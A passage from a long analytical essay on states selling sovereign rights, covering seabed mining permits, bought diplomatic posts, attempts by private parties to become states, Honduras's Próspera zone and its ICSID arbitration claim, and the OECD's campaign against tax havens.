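The Metals Company then turned to the United States, which never joined the convention and has its own seabed mining law. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects the American ocean agency, NOAA, to decide on an exploration licence and a mining permit by mid-December 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that two conservation groups have sued over NOAA's handling of the exploration application, objecting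 that it didn't release the relevant documents for public review. An American permit wouldn't oblige other countries to accept the mining as lawful, but it would give the company an alternative to Nauru's sponsorship and leave Nauru with much less bargaining power.

### Diplomatic posts and passports

Morris lists diplomatic passports among the things Nauru has sold. The passport doesn't give buyers the immunity from arrest and lawsuits that they may hope for. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, immunity depends on holding a post that the host country has accepted. The host can reject or expel a diplomat without giving a reason, and other countries owe him protection only while he travels to or from his post. The immunity belongs to the state that appointed him, and that state can waive it.

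In 2018, the tennis champion Boris Becker tried to use a diplomatic appointment from the Central African Republic to stop bankruptcy proceedings in London. The country's foreign minister said that Becker's diplomatic passport was a fake made from a stolen blank. Becker insisted that it was genuine but later dropped his claim to immunity.

Even a real diplomatic appointment can fail to give its holder immunity. In 2014 St Lucia made Walid Juffali, a Saudi billionaire, its representative to the International Maritime Organization in London. He then claimed immunity when his former wife sued him for a divorce settlement. A High Court judge found that he had done no work in the post and had obtained it to defeat her claim. The Court of Appeal held in 2016 that neither point mattered, because Britain had accepted the appointment and the courts couldn't question it. His claim to immunity still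 failed because he lived permanently in Britain, and a diplomat who is a permanent resident of the host country is immune only for official acts.

On that reasoning, a buyer who lived elsewhere might have escaped the lawsuit, at least until Britain expelled him or St Lucia waived his immunity. A company would need a person to hold the post, as it would with citizenship.

### Can a private buyer become a state?

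King Leopold II of Belgium privately controlled the International Association of the Congo. Between 1879 and 1884 his agents, led by the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, collected hundreds of treaties in which African chiefs supposedly gave up their land and their right to govern it. Many of the chiefs couldn't read what they were signing. One treaty promised each chief a piece of cloth a month.

In *Rogue Empires* (2017), the historian Steven Press traces the idea to Borneo. The sultan of Brunei had granted the English adventurer James Brooke the right to rule Sarawak, and European investors later acquired much of the island's north from local sultans. Leopold's supporters could point to Borneo to argue that African chiefs had also sold their authority to private people.

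But European governments didn't accept that the treaties made the association a state. Leopold got recognition by offering each power something it wanted. He promised free trade, which appealed to the United States, Britain and Germany. He promised France the first chance to buy the territory if the association ever sold it, which gave France's rivals a reason to keep the association from failing. The United States recognised the association's flag in April 1884, after lobbying by a former American envoy to Belgium. Germany followed in November and Britain in December. Nearly every government at the Berlin conference on Africa had recognised the association by the time the conference ended in February 1885.

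The association became the Congo Free State, with Leopold as its ruler. He later broke much of the free-trade promise by reserving rubber and ivory for himself and favoured companies. His agents took hostages and killed people to force villagers to collect rubber, and many historians put the resulting deaths in the millions. Belgium took over the colony in 1908 after an international campaign. Recognition had helped shield Leopold from outside interference for more than twenty years.

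Modern attempts have failed. Paddy Roy Bates, a former British army officer, occupied a wartime gun platform off the English coast and declared it the Principality of Sealand in 1967. An English court decided the next year that it couldn't try him over a shooting incident there, because the platform stood outside British waters. The court decided only how far English criminal law reached, though Sealand's supporters treat the ruling as recognition. A German court held in 1978 that a platform isn't territory and that its occupants weren't a people. Britain extended its territorial waters past the platform in 1987. A company called HavenCo tried to run a data centre there from 2000, beyond other countries' laws, but it failed.

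Vít Jedlička, a Czech politician, proclaimed Liberland in 2015 on about seven square kilometres of land beside the Danube. Croatia says the land is Serbian, and Serbia doesn't claim it, but Croatian police control access and have removed settlers. No UN member recognises Sealand or Liberland.

Leopold was already a king whom other governments would receive, and he had armed men and a chain of stations along the Congo river. More importantly, the major powers preferred his association to a rival taking the territory, and they ignored the claims of the Africans who lived there. Sealand and Liberland offer other governments almost nothing, and recognising either would annoy Britain or Croatia. Leopold's method would also be much harder to repeat today, since nearly all habitable land belongs to a recognised state and colonised peoples have a right to self-determination under international law.

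The Order of Malta, a Catholic order without territory, has diplomatic relations with more than 100 states. But it governed Rhodes and later Malta for centuries, and a buyer cannot purchase that history.

A rich company might persuade one poor government to recognise it as a state. The company could then open an embassy in that country, but other countries would have no duty to accept its passports or ship flags. Joining the UN would require nine votes in the Security Council, no veto from a permanent member and a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. Abkhazia has its own territory, more than 200,000 people and Russian troops to protect it, but is still far from membership.

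## Próspera: a privately run city under Honduran law

A company may be able to govern part of a state, though it can't become one. Honduras Próspera, a company registered in Delaware, set up a zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán with its own taxes, business law and arbitration centre. The Honduran Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the legal basis for such zones had been void from the start, but Próspera is still operating.

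### How Honduras made the zones legal

In 2011 the Honduran Congress approved special development regions, which would have had their own laws and courts. Paul Romer, whose talk on charter cities had helped promote the idea, withdrew from the project in September 2012. He complained that the government had made a deal with investors without telling the transparency committee he was supposed to lead.

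Opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history that takes their side. Honduras's constitution bars Congress from ever amending a few articles, including those on national territory and the form of government. Four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber voted to strike the regions down, and the Supreme Court then did so in October 2012.

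That December, Congress removed those four judges, officially because they had ruled against a law for purging the police. Tercera Información calls the removal a coup that cleared the way for the zones. In 2023, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Honduras had removed the judges arbitrarily.

Congress amended the constitution again in January 2013, this time to create the ZEDEs, and passed the law that governs them later that year. *Creating the First Honduran ZEDE*, by the company's founder and colleagues, reports that 102 of 128 deputies voted in favour. The Supreme Court upheld the new framework in May 2014, unanimously according to the same paper. The court no longer included the four judges who had objected most strongly to the earlier version of the zones, though this does not prove that Congress removed them because of the zones.

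### What Honduras kept

The clearest neutral account of the legal framework is ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), from the tribunal hearing the company's claim against Honduras. Under the 2013 amendments, a zone remained subject to national law on sovereignty, the justice system, defence, foreign relations, elections, and identity documents and passports. Próspera therefore couldn't sell Honduran citizenship. CSIS's *Prosperity Must Be a Cornerstone of Fostering Honduran Democracy* makes the supporters' case that this list answers the charge that Honduras gave up its sovereignty.

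The founders read the ZEDE law as leaving much less Honduran law in force. By their account, only the laws on national symbols, territory and crime applied inside a zone. A zone could write its own rules on almost everything else, including tax, business and employment.

Honduras had only partial control even over criminal law. The national code defined the crimes, but Próspera's charter provided for police, prosecutors and prisons under the zone's exclusive control. The zone had set up none of these by 2021. Instead, the company and its main contractor had agreements with residents that imposed large civil penalties for assault or fraud.

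National oversight came from the Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices (CAMP, from its Spanish initials). It approved each zone, reviewed its rules and appointed its chief official, the Technical Secretary. CSIS's *This Time, Try Supporting Honduran Democracy* describes the committee as self-perpetuating and notes that its members included a Habsburg, a son of Ronald Reagan and the American anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist. The founders answer that an all-Honduran standing committee reviewed the rules. However, most new rules took effect automatically if CAMP didn't object within 15 to 60 days, so an overworked or friendly committee could approve them by doing nothing.

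CAMP knew who it was dealing with. The founders say it asked for background checks on shareholders and senior officers, proof of funds and clear title to the land. The tribunal's chronology shows that the company applied and won approval on the same day, 29 December 2017, but the two sides had been talking since the spring of 2016.

### Who governs Próspera?

The makeup of the governing council suggests that the zone is a private, for-profit city, although Próspera describes it as a local government similar to a municipality. The Technical Secretary can make a rule only if two-thirds of the council's nine members approve it.

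| Seats | Who fills them at first | Who fills them once the zone is densely populated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Technical Secretary) | CAMP | Residents nominate, CAMP approves |
| 4 | The company | The company |
| 4 | Landowners | Residents |

In 2021 the company owned all the land in the zone, so it could in effect choose eight of the nine members. Even after residents gain their seats, the company will control four votes, enough to block any new rule, because passing one will take six. The residents could likewise block rules the company wants. Once there are 10,000 residents, they can also repeal any rule by referendum, but they can't propose new rules that way.

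The founders say this arrangement encourages the council to plan for the long term, because the company makes money only if the land becomes valuable, which may take decades. That is an incentive to provide good roads and honest courts, but a weaker reason to look after tenants, who would rather have low rents than high land values.

### Choosing another country's rules

A firm in one of nine regulated industries, such as health, finance or construction, can choose to follow Honduran regulations or those of any of 30 other places, including Estonia and Singapore. It can also ask the council for rules written for its kind of business, which its competitors can then use too. A firm that does neither can operate under general law but must pay triple damages if it harms someone.

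A clinic could choose Danish health rules, but Danish inspectors wouldn't check that it followed them. The zone relies mainly on lawsuits, which any resident may bring against a firm that breaks its chosen rules. The loser pays the costs, and firms must carry insurance so that a winning plaintiff gets paid. Lawsuits may work well for a collapsed wall or an unpaid bill, but they will probably work less well for harm that appears years later or that patients can't easily trace to a treatment.

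By default, civil disputes go to the Próspera Arbitration Center, whose judges include retired judges from Arizona. It must settle many cases within 60 days, whereas Honduran courts take 20 months on average, according to the founders. People can agree to use another arbitrator. The centre is also the default forum for claims against the zone. A resident suing Próspera might reasonably want a judge from elsewhere, because the company founded the centre, together with American judges and legal scholars, and the centre has now joined the company as a claimant against Honduras.

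### Taxes and fees

People pay 5% of what they earn in the zone, and companies pay 1% of their revenue. The zone also has an effective sales tax of 2.5% and an annual tax of 1% on the value of land. The founders wanted no income tax, but CAMP insisted on one, partly because it feared that the European Union would put Próspera on its blacklist of tax havens.

The ZEDE law reserved 12% of a zone's tax revenue for national purposes such as courts and defence. On an income of $50,000, the zone would collect $2,500 and set aside $300 for those purposes. CSIS's critical article cites an estimate that by 2026 the zones' exemptions would cost Honduras as much as all its current import taxes brought in. Losses that large would require far more of the economy to move into the zones than actually has.

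According to the founders, residency costs $260 a year for Hondurans and $1,300 for foreigners. Applicants must supply identification and pass checks against criminal and sanctions databases. Any person or company can become an "e-resident" for $130 a year without living there. More recently, Próspera has also made an offer to AI agents. Its minimum wage is 10% higher than Honduras's.

### A guarantee against new laws

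Investors building a city want to know that the rules will last. Under the ZEDE law, a Technical Secretary could sign an agreement that kept the law in force for an investor for at least ten years after a repeal. Próspera's Technical Secretary signed such an agreement with the company in March 2021, and the two amended it that November, ten days before a general election. Honduras denies that the agreement binds the state.

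The length of the guarantee is also uncertain. As the tribunal summarises the agreement, protection runs until January 2064 or ten years after repeal, whichever comes first. Congress repealed the law in April 2022, so protection would end in April 2032. But in its *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* (2024), Próspera maintains that the repeal can't lawfully apply to it until at least January 2064. Deloitte (2024) explains that the 50-year figure matches a guarantee in Honduras's investment treaty with Kuwait. Próspera is an American company, but it argues that other treaties entitle it to the same treatment as a Kuwaiti investor.

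The company has also guaranteed residents of the zone that later rules won't harm them. But its disclaimer now warns that anyone who relies on Próspera's legal stability does so at their own risk, and that the political situation may excuse the company and others from obligations that depend on that stability. Residents therefore have less protection than the company claims for itself.

### What the company has built

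The company planned to start with 188 acres, including about a kilometre of beach, and was negotiating for another 350. In 2021, as the company prepared to take its first applications from residents, The Star's *A private tech city opens for business in Honduras* described airy offices, outdoor workspaces with sea views and a 3,500-page legal code. The company had also expanded its plans to La Ceiba, a port on the mainland.

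Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main written argument to the tribunal, describes "a transformative platform" for creating jobs but lists more modest achievements for 2021 and 2022. The company acquired "luxury infrastructure", began selling flats at Duna Residences and laid the legal foundations for a financial centre. It also commissioned plans from Deloitte for key industries and from Jacobs Engineering for a manufacturing hub.

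The company says investment in the project exceeds $100 million. Supporters' job figures are vaguer. National Review's *Left-Wing President Snuffing Out a Source of Economic Hope for Hondurans* (2024) refers to "thousands of workers and businesses", but that covers every ZEDE in Honduras, and some of those businesses may exist mainly on paper. Independent figures are scarce. Criterio.hn, a Honduran investigative outlet, estimates that the zone has taken over 3% of Roatán, but that doesn't show whether the project is succeeding.

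The arbitration may provide a better check. *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026) reports that the tribunal's members planned to visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October 2026 to inspect the investments. The company blames the government for much of what is missing, saying the repeal hurt its fundraising and scared off businesses. That is plausible, but the repeal also makes it impossible to tell how the city would have done if Honduras had left it alone.

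### The dispute with Crawfish Rock

The zone's first parcel lies just south of Crawfish Rock, a small fishing village whose people mostly speak English. Many villagers feared that Próspera would eventually take their land. The fear had a legal basis, since the ZEDE law allowed the state to expropriate land for a zone.

The founders point out that both CAMP and the zone's council have banned expropriation for expanding Próspera. Honduras's history of land seizures gave both bodies good reason to do this. But the zone and its overseers made these rules themselves and could have changed them. Villagers had no vote on the council because they lived outside the zone.

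The company says that neighbouring communities supported the project in 2018 and 2019, and that it has invested in their development. But Criterio.hn reported that the owners of the Pristine Bay resort had built a wall a few metres from the village, and that foreigners were controlling access to beaches that are public under Honduran law. The wall is weaker evidence against Próspera if the owners built it before the resort became part of the project, though villagers may care less about who built it than about whether they can still reach the sea.

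### Repeal in 2022

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after campaigning against the zones. In April 2022, Congress voted unanimously to abolish them. Even the National Party, which had created the zones, voted for repeal.

Congress needed two decrees to abolish the zones because it had written them into both ordinary law and the constitution. The decree repealing the ZEDE law took effect immediately. The amendment removing the zones from the constitution needed another two-thirds vote in the next session, which it never got. For more than two years, the constitution still provided for the zones, but Honduras had no law to govern them.

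Honduras Próspera (2022) responded that it had relied on specific guarantees when it invested and would carry on. Fernando García, Castro's commissioner against the zones, argued the government's case in an interview with Spring (2022). Spring calls ZEDEs an extreme form of neoliberalism.

### The ruling that the zones were void from the start

The rector of Honduras's national university had challenged the ZEDE law in July 2021, before Castro's election. In February 2024 a majority of the constitutional chamber found the whole framework unconstitutional. The chamber's decision had to be unanimous, so the case went to the full Supreme Court, which reached the same conclusion on 20 September.

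The court declared the framework unconstitutional *ex tunc*, meaning from the beginning. This went much further than a repeal, which normally ends a law only from that date onwards. The ZEDE law promised investors at least ten more years after a repeal, but if the law was never valid, neither was that promise. The company's best remaining protection is therefore in treaties, outside Honduran law. According to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), it is claiming about $10.7 billion at ICSID. Honduras left ICSID in 2024 and rejoined in August 2026.

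The company says the court was "stacked" and that its judges ignored basic principles of Honduran law. Congress had elected those judges in 2023 through a deal among the three main parties, so Castro's party didn't choose them alone. Opponents can make a stronger complaint about the 2014 ruling, because it came after Congress had removed judges in the middle of their terms. An investor reading the record in 2017 would have found that the Supreme Court had approved semi-autonomous zones after those removals but rejected a very similar scheme before them.

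### A new president and a criminal complaint

Nasry Asfura, of the National Party, became president in January 2026. In September, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) reported that the zones were still legally void, though Próspera's investors might have expected him to rescue them. Asfura had more urgent problems. *Honduras under Nasry Asfura* (Avelar, 2026) describes a first six months marked by spending cuts, poor health care, growing insecurity and the return of former president Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led Congress when it created the ZEDEs. An American court had sentenced Hernández to 45 years for drug trafficking before Donald Trump pardoned him.

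In September 2026 Próspera swore in a "civil prosecutor". The appointment concerned the justice system, one of the areas in which the 2013 amendments had kept zones under national law. Dagoberto Aspra, the attorney general who represents the Honduran state in court, had been considering talks with the zone, but the appointment led him to consider legal action instead (Lopez 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*).

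Days later his office filed a criminal complaint against the new prosecutor, Alberto Hernández Franks, and another zone official, Jorge Colindres. It accused them of treason and usurping public functions, on the grounds that no appointment under a void law can be valid. Honduras's public prosecutors, who work separately from Aspra, have to decide whether to bring charges. Treason accusations are common in this dispute. A group of jurists accused 126 members of Congress of treason over the special regions of 2011.

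Próspera responded the next day by proposing talks that would include Aspra's office, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Ortega (2026) reported in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede* that Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council had already called for talks, but only within the terms of the court's ruling.

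### How a void zone stays open

Próspera operates because its company and residents still follow its rules and nobody has forced it to close. The company told the tribunal in October 2025 that officials had harassed it but had "stopped short" of shutting it down. By June 2026, El Mostrador was reporting that Próspera was strengthening its control over its part of Roatán.

Much of the system can run from day to day without the government's consent. Residents have signed contracts agreeing to private arbitration, and the company can enforce many of its terms by suspending access to the zone's registers. But someone who buys a flat in the zone may eventually need a Honduran court to recognise the title, and a company registered only there may need a bank in another country to accept that it exists. The court and the bank could reasonably ask what legal force the registration has after the 2024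 ruling.

Closing the zone by force would also be awkward for Honduras while it is defending a claim that it unlawfully took the company's property. If Próspera stays open, the government can argue that the company still has its buildings and business. Leaving it open also lets the company act as if it had never lost in court.

### Two accounts of the same history

Promoters say the government broke its word after Congress amended the constitution, the Supreme Court approved the change, and CAMP negotiated the charter with the company. Honduras Próspera (2023) argues that Honduras's own actions show the zone was lawful. National Review adds that people working in the zones got no warning of the court's later ruling against the zones and no chance to present their case.

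Opponents argue that the government never had the right to make the promise. Tercera Información stresses that Congress removed the judges who stood in the way, and that the executive then filled CAMP with Hernández's allies. In *Próspera*, written for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Flores (2026) sees the zone's survival as proof that the law punishes only the weak.

Rosales, a National Party politician, took a position between the two, calling the arrangements "legal, but not constitutional" in *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras*. That fits the record fairly well, since the company followed the procedures it was given, but the first court to examine the idea had said that Congress had no power to create such places. Whether Honduras should pay for the company's losses is a separate question, because a state can owe compensation for a promise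 it had no right to make.

### Destiny on Nevis

St Kitts and Nevis, which sells citizenship, may host a similar project. In 2025 its parliament passed a law allowing special sustainability zones, whose terms the government can agree with a private developer. Olivier Janssens, a Belgian-born bitcoin investor, wants to build a community called Destiny on the south coast of Nevis.

Destiny would rest on an ordinary law rather than a constitutional amendment, so a later parliament could probably repeal it more easily than Honduras repealed the ZEDEs. But Honduras has more than ten million people and can withstand a dispute with one developer. Nevis has about 13,000, and a large project could soon become one of its main employers and sources of revenue. Its government might then find the zone very hard to close, even if the law allowed it.

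## Investment arbitration: can the seller take back what it sold?

Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling, the company behind Próspera has had little left to rely on in Honduran law. It is asking three arbitrators to make Honduras restore the company's rights or pay $1.63 billion. The case is an investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor claims damages from a state before a private tribunal. It is at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for such disputes.

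### How a company can sue a state

An investor can't take a state to arbitration without the state's consent. Governments mostly give that consent in advance, in treaties where they offer to arbitrate with any investor from the other country. The investor accepts the offer by filing a claim. A state that belongs to ICSID must still consent in writing, in a contract, an investment law or a treaty (ICSID 2026).

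Próspera relies on CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. The treaty requires "fair and equitable treatment", which many tribunals take to cover expectations that a government created itself, for example by promising in writing not to change the law. It also entitles American investors to treatment as good as Honduras gives anyone else, and the company uses this rule to claim the 50-year guarantee in Honduras's treaty with Kuwait. CAFTA-DR also requires a government to pay compensation if it takes an investor's property or makes it worthless. The company makes this claim only if Honduras maintains that the company's rights no longer exist.

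A state can't excuse a breach of a treaty by pointing to its own law, so the Supreme Court's ruling doesn't defeat the claim. The company also lists the ruling among the acts it challenges.

### Choosing a nationality

Many treaties give a company the nationality of the place where it is registered. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), a majority of the tribunal let a Lithuanian company sue Ukraine even though Ukrainians owned 99% of it. An investor can therefore get treaty protection for little more than the fee to register a company, provided it registers the company early enough. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when Australia was already planning plain cigarette packaging, and in 2015 a tribunal rejected its claim as an abuse.

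CAFTA-DR also lets a government refuse protection to a company that does no real business in a member country and has owners from outside the treaty area. El Salvador used this rule in 2012 against a mining company whose Canadian parent had moved it from the Cayman Islands to Nevada. Honduras would find the rule harder to use against Próspera, because two of the claimants are Delaware companies, one is from Texas, and the founder and several of the best-known investors are American.

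### The case so far

Honduras Próspera asked for talks in June 2022 and warned of a claim in September. Both letters apparently went unanswered, according to the tribunal's 2025 decision, published by ICSID. The company filed its request for arbitration that December.

Honduras first objected that the company should have gone to the Honduran courts before seeking arbitration. International law traditionally requires this, but ICSID's members give up the requirement unless they state otherwise. Honduras pointed to its 1988 decree approving ICSID membership, which required investors to use its courts first. Honduras had never notified ICSID of this condition or relied on it in earlier cases.

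In February 2025 the arbitrators accepted that the decree had created a valid condition, but found that Honduras had given it up by joining CAFTA-DR. That treaty makes investors waive any local lawsuit before they go to arbitration, so Honduras couldn't also require them to finish one. The arbitrators added that a lawsuit would have been pointless because the Supreme Court had already upheld the repeal and annulled the zones.

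Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* questions the first reason, because an investor could sue in Honduras and then waive the lawsuit before the treaty's three-year deadline. The investor might even get a final ruling in that time, as the Supreme Court decided on the repeal in less than three years. This objection seems right, but the tribunal's second reason would still have let the claim proceed.

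The company filed its main written argument, the memorial, in October 2025. In January 2026 Honduras asked the tribunal to rule on its six remaining objections before hearing the rest of the case, which could have ended the case early. Two of the objections were that Honduras's essential security interests were at stake and that Próspera had never complied with the ZEDE law. The tribunal refused the request in March. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the arbitrators explained that these two objections depended on much the same facts as the main dispute, and that the other four wouldn't dispose of every claim. They also noted that the case had already lasted three years.

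Honduras's argument about the ZEDE law may be its best, because a tribunal can deny protection to an investment that was unlawful from the start. But Honduras's own oversight committee, CAMP, certified the zone, which weakens the argument. The arbitrators have not yet decided whether Honduras broke the treaty.

### Is the claim for $10.7 billion or $1.6 billion?

The company is asking for $1.63 billion. In 2022, it announced that damages could reach $10.775 billion if it lost its whole investment, a sum the German solidarity group Öku-Büro saw mainly as a threat to make Honduras negotiate. Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras' Objection To Island City Investors' $10B Claim* (2025) correctly reported a $10.7 billion claim, since it appeared before the memorial. Some later reports, including IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026), kept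 using the old number. Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) gives the current one.

A similar number, $10.6 billion, does appear in Honduras Próspera's memorial, but as the average value of the company's own business plan. The plan had four versions, worth $1.4 billion, $4.7 billion, $9.9 billion and $26.4 billion. The most optimistic assumed that 1.6 million people would live in the zone by 2049. Without it, the average falls to $5.3 billion. The company uses the $10.6 billion figure to make its actual claim look cautious.

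The company's experts calculated the $1.63 billion by estimating its future profits and reducing them for delay and risk. They used a yearly discount rate of 9.37%, at which $100 million expected in ten years is worth about $41 million today ($100 million ÷ 1.0937¹⁰). If the business also has a 69.8% chance of succeeding, the expected value falls to about $28.5 million. The table applies the experts' chances of success to values they had already discounted.

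| Part of the plan | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city on Roatán | $1,100 million | 69.8% | $768 million |
| Port and industrial park at La Ceiba | $297 million | 69.8% | $207 million |
| Later expansion on Roatán | $1,300 million | 48.7% | $633 million |
| Total | $2,697 million | | $1,608 million |

The expansion has a lower chance because it could go ahead only if the first city succeeded. The experts add what the company could have got for its property if the business had failed, which brings the total to $1.69 billion, allowing for rounding. They then subtract $63.7 million, mostly for property the company still owns, which leaves $1.63 billion.

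The chance of success is the least reliable number in this calculation. The experts took it from the five-year survival rates of American management and property companies, adjusted for voluntary closures. But the plan called for a city of 60,000 people, and a property firm can survive for five years without building anything like that. With a 20% chance of success for the first two parts and 4% for the expansion, the table's total would be $331 million, although the property would then add more.

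The memorial also gives some idea of what the legal status was worth. The experts value the company's property at $354.3 million if the business had failed but the zone's laws had survived, and at $65.4 million without those laws. Part of the gap arises because the higher figure relies on appraisals and the lower one on purchase prices adjusted for inflation.

Tribunals disagree about whether to compensate investors for the expected profits of a business that never operated. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), the arbitrators refused to estimate the profits of a landfill that had never opened and awarded roughly what the company had spent. But in 2019 another tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay more than $4 billion in damages over a copper and gold mine that Tethyan never built. Próspera's investors have put in about $166 million, and the claim is for almost ten times that amount.

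### Leaving ICSID and coming back

Honduras gave notice in February 2024 that it was leaving ICSID, and its exit took effect on 25 August that year, according to ICSID (2024). Leaving couldn't stop the Próspera case, because the company had filed its claim 14 months before Honduras gave notice. Under the ICSID Convention, neither side can withdraw its consent once both have given it, and leaving doesn't affect consent given before the notice.

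The six months before the exit also gave other investors time to file. InsiderPH's *Razon's ICTSI files arbitration vs Honduras as country exits investor protection treaty* (2024) reports that a Philippine port operator did so. *Inversiones mafiosas contra Honduras* (2024), from the campaign group TNI, counts 19 claims against the country in all and describes an "avalanche" in 2023 and 2024. Some future claims remained possible after Honduras left ICSID, because CAFTA-DR also allows arbitration under United Nations rules.

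President Asfura signed the ICSID Convention again in March 2026, and Honduras rejoined on 16 August. In the announcement (ICSID, 2026), World Bank president Ajay Banga argued that investors invest more readily when they trust governments to honour contracts. IISD reports that civil society and Indigenous groups fear the system puts foreign capital ahead of local people's rights. Rejoining makes little difference to Próspera's claim, which had continued while Honduras was not a member.

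### Bribery and fraud

A buyer who bribed an official to get a right may be unable to defend it. World Duty Free, an Isle of Man company, claimed that Kenya had destroyed its airport shop business. Its owner admitted giving President Daniel arap Moi $2 million in 1989 but called it a personal donation. In 2006 the tribunal ruled that the payment was a bribe and that no claim could rest on a contract obtained that way. Kenya won because of its own president's corruption, and the arbitrators were troubled that it hadn't tried to prosecute him.

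That case rested on a contract, but the same can happen under a treaty. Metal-Tech, an Israeli company, sued Uzbekistan over a metals plant. Its chief executive testified that the company had paid consultants about $4 million, and one of them was the prime minister's brother. The arbitrators asked what work the consultants had done, and the company couldn't give a convincing answer. The treaty covered only investments made in accordance with Uzbek law, so in 2013 the tribunal ruled that it had no jurisdiction.

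Nigeria discovered the corruption much later. In 2010 it agreed to supply gas to P&ID, a British Virgin Islands company that was to build a processing plant. Neither side carried out the deal. Arbitrators in London awarded P&ID $6.6 billion in 2017 for 20 years of lost profits, and interest raised this to over $11 billion. In October 2023 the English High Court found that P&ID had bribed a Nigerian official, given false evidence and kept Nigeria's confidential legal papers during the arbitration. The court then set the award aside.

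An English court could overturn the award against Nigeria because the arbitration was based in London, but no national court can overturn an ICSID award. A state has to ask an ICSID committee to annul it on narrow grounds, such as a serious breach of procedure, or ask for a revision because of decisive new facts. A government that discovers a bribe after losing at ICSID is therefore in a harder position than Nigeria was.

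As the arbitrators describe it, Honduras's objection about the ZEDE law concerns how Próspera was set up and includes no allegation of bribery. Former president Hernández's drug-trafficking conviction wouldn't be enough to prove corruption in this case, because Honduras would have to connect the wrongdoing to the company's investment.

### How often states win

States win more of these cases than investors do. According to counts from the early 2020s by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, states had won about 37% of concluded cases and investors had won damages in about 28%. The parties had settled roughly a fifth, and most of the rest had lapsed. Investors who win tend to get well under half of what they asked for. But these figures leave out what states spend on defending themselves, and settlements may include large payments.

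Honduras has recently had mixed results in arbitration. In October 2026 a tribunal dismissed a $460 million claim against it by the Mexican company JLL Capital for lack of jurisdiction (Sarmiento, *¡Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital*, 2026). JLL had argued that Honduran court proceedings involving its subsidiary amounted to expropriation (Estrategia & Negocios, *Honduras obtiene fallo favorable en Ciadi y evita pagar US$460 millones*, 2026). A month earlier, *Split Tribunal Allows $160M Electricity Claim Against Honduras To Proceed* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that a divided tribunal was letting Guatemalan solar investors pursue their claim.

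### Could Próspera get its zone back?

In its memorial, Próspera first seeks restitution, which would require Honduras to recognise its rights for the full guaranteed period and stop interfering with the zone. But CAFTA-DR allows a tribunal to order restitution only of property, and even then the state may pay damages instead. So if Próspera wins, Honduras can keep its ban and pay damages.

Investors also have much stronger means of collecting money than of recovering a legal status. Every ICSID member must enforce the financial part of an award as if its own courts had ordered the payment, but it doesn't have to enforce an order to restore a law. The investor can therefore try to seize the losing state's property abroad. Embassies, warships and central bank reserves are usually immune from seizure, but commercial property often isn't.

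Cairn, a British oil company, used this method against India, although its award came from outside ICSID. The tribunal had ordered India to drop a tax demand and pay damages. In 2021 Cairn persuaded a French court to let it freeze about 20 Indian state properties in Paris. Weeks later India repealed the tax rule behind the demand, and then refunded about $1 billion. Dropping a tax demand is much easier than letting a private company govern part of an island again.

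Honduras probably has few commercial assets abroad for Próspera to seize, but an unpaid award would make borrowing harder. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Honduras threatens withdrawal from investment dispute tribunal over $11 billion claim* put the original claim at about two-thirds of the country's annual budget. On that basis, $1.63 billion would be about a tenth. The company also wants interest at four percentage points above a standard American lending rate, so delay would be expensive.

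A large award can still help an investor bargain for the right itself. Pakistan settled with Tethyan's owners in 2022, and one of them, Barrick, returned to the mine with a half share. Asfura's government could try a similar settlement, but a mining licence needs far less political support than a self-governing zone. Honduras would probably have to amend its constitution again, and its Supreme Court has already struck down such zones twice.

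## How larger states and international bodies close the trade

Próspera can seek damages from Honduras because Honduras made it promises, but the European Union made none to people who bought Vanuatu passports, so they have no such claim against it for ending visa-free travel.

*Havens in a Storm* (2006), by the political scientist Jason Sharman, describes how a group of mostly tiny states defeated a campaign by some of the world's richest governments. Their victory is the best-known evidence against the view that bought sovereignty lasts only while powerful states tolerate it.

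### The OECD's failed campaign

In 1998 the OECD published a report on what it called harmful tax competition. The OECD threatened sanctions against about 40 tax havens unless they collected information on suspected tax evaders and shared it on request, according to Kudrle (2008). In June 2000 it publicly named 35 havens. By April 2002 only seven were left on its list of uncooperative havens, including Nauru, Vanuatu and Liberia. The others had promised to cooperate, but many did so on condition that OECD members accepted the same rules, and the OECD never imposed the sanctions.

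Sharman thinks the havens won because the contest was about words. Martin Hearson explains in *The OECD and the lost battle to impose sanctions on tax havens* (LSE Business Review, 2016) that the OECD's influence depended on its reputation for neutral expertise, which made open coercion awkward. The havens replied that every country may set its own taxes, and pointed out that Switzerland and Luxembourg, both OECD members, refused to be bound by the project. The OECD generally favoured tax competition, so it eventually replaced "harmful tax competition" with "harmful tax practices".

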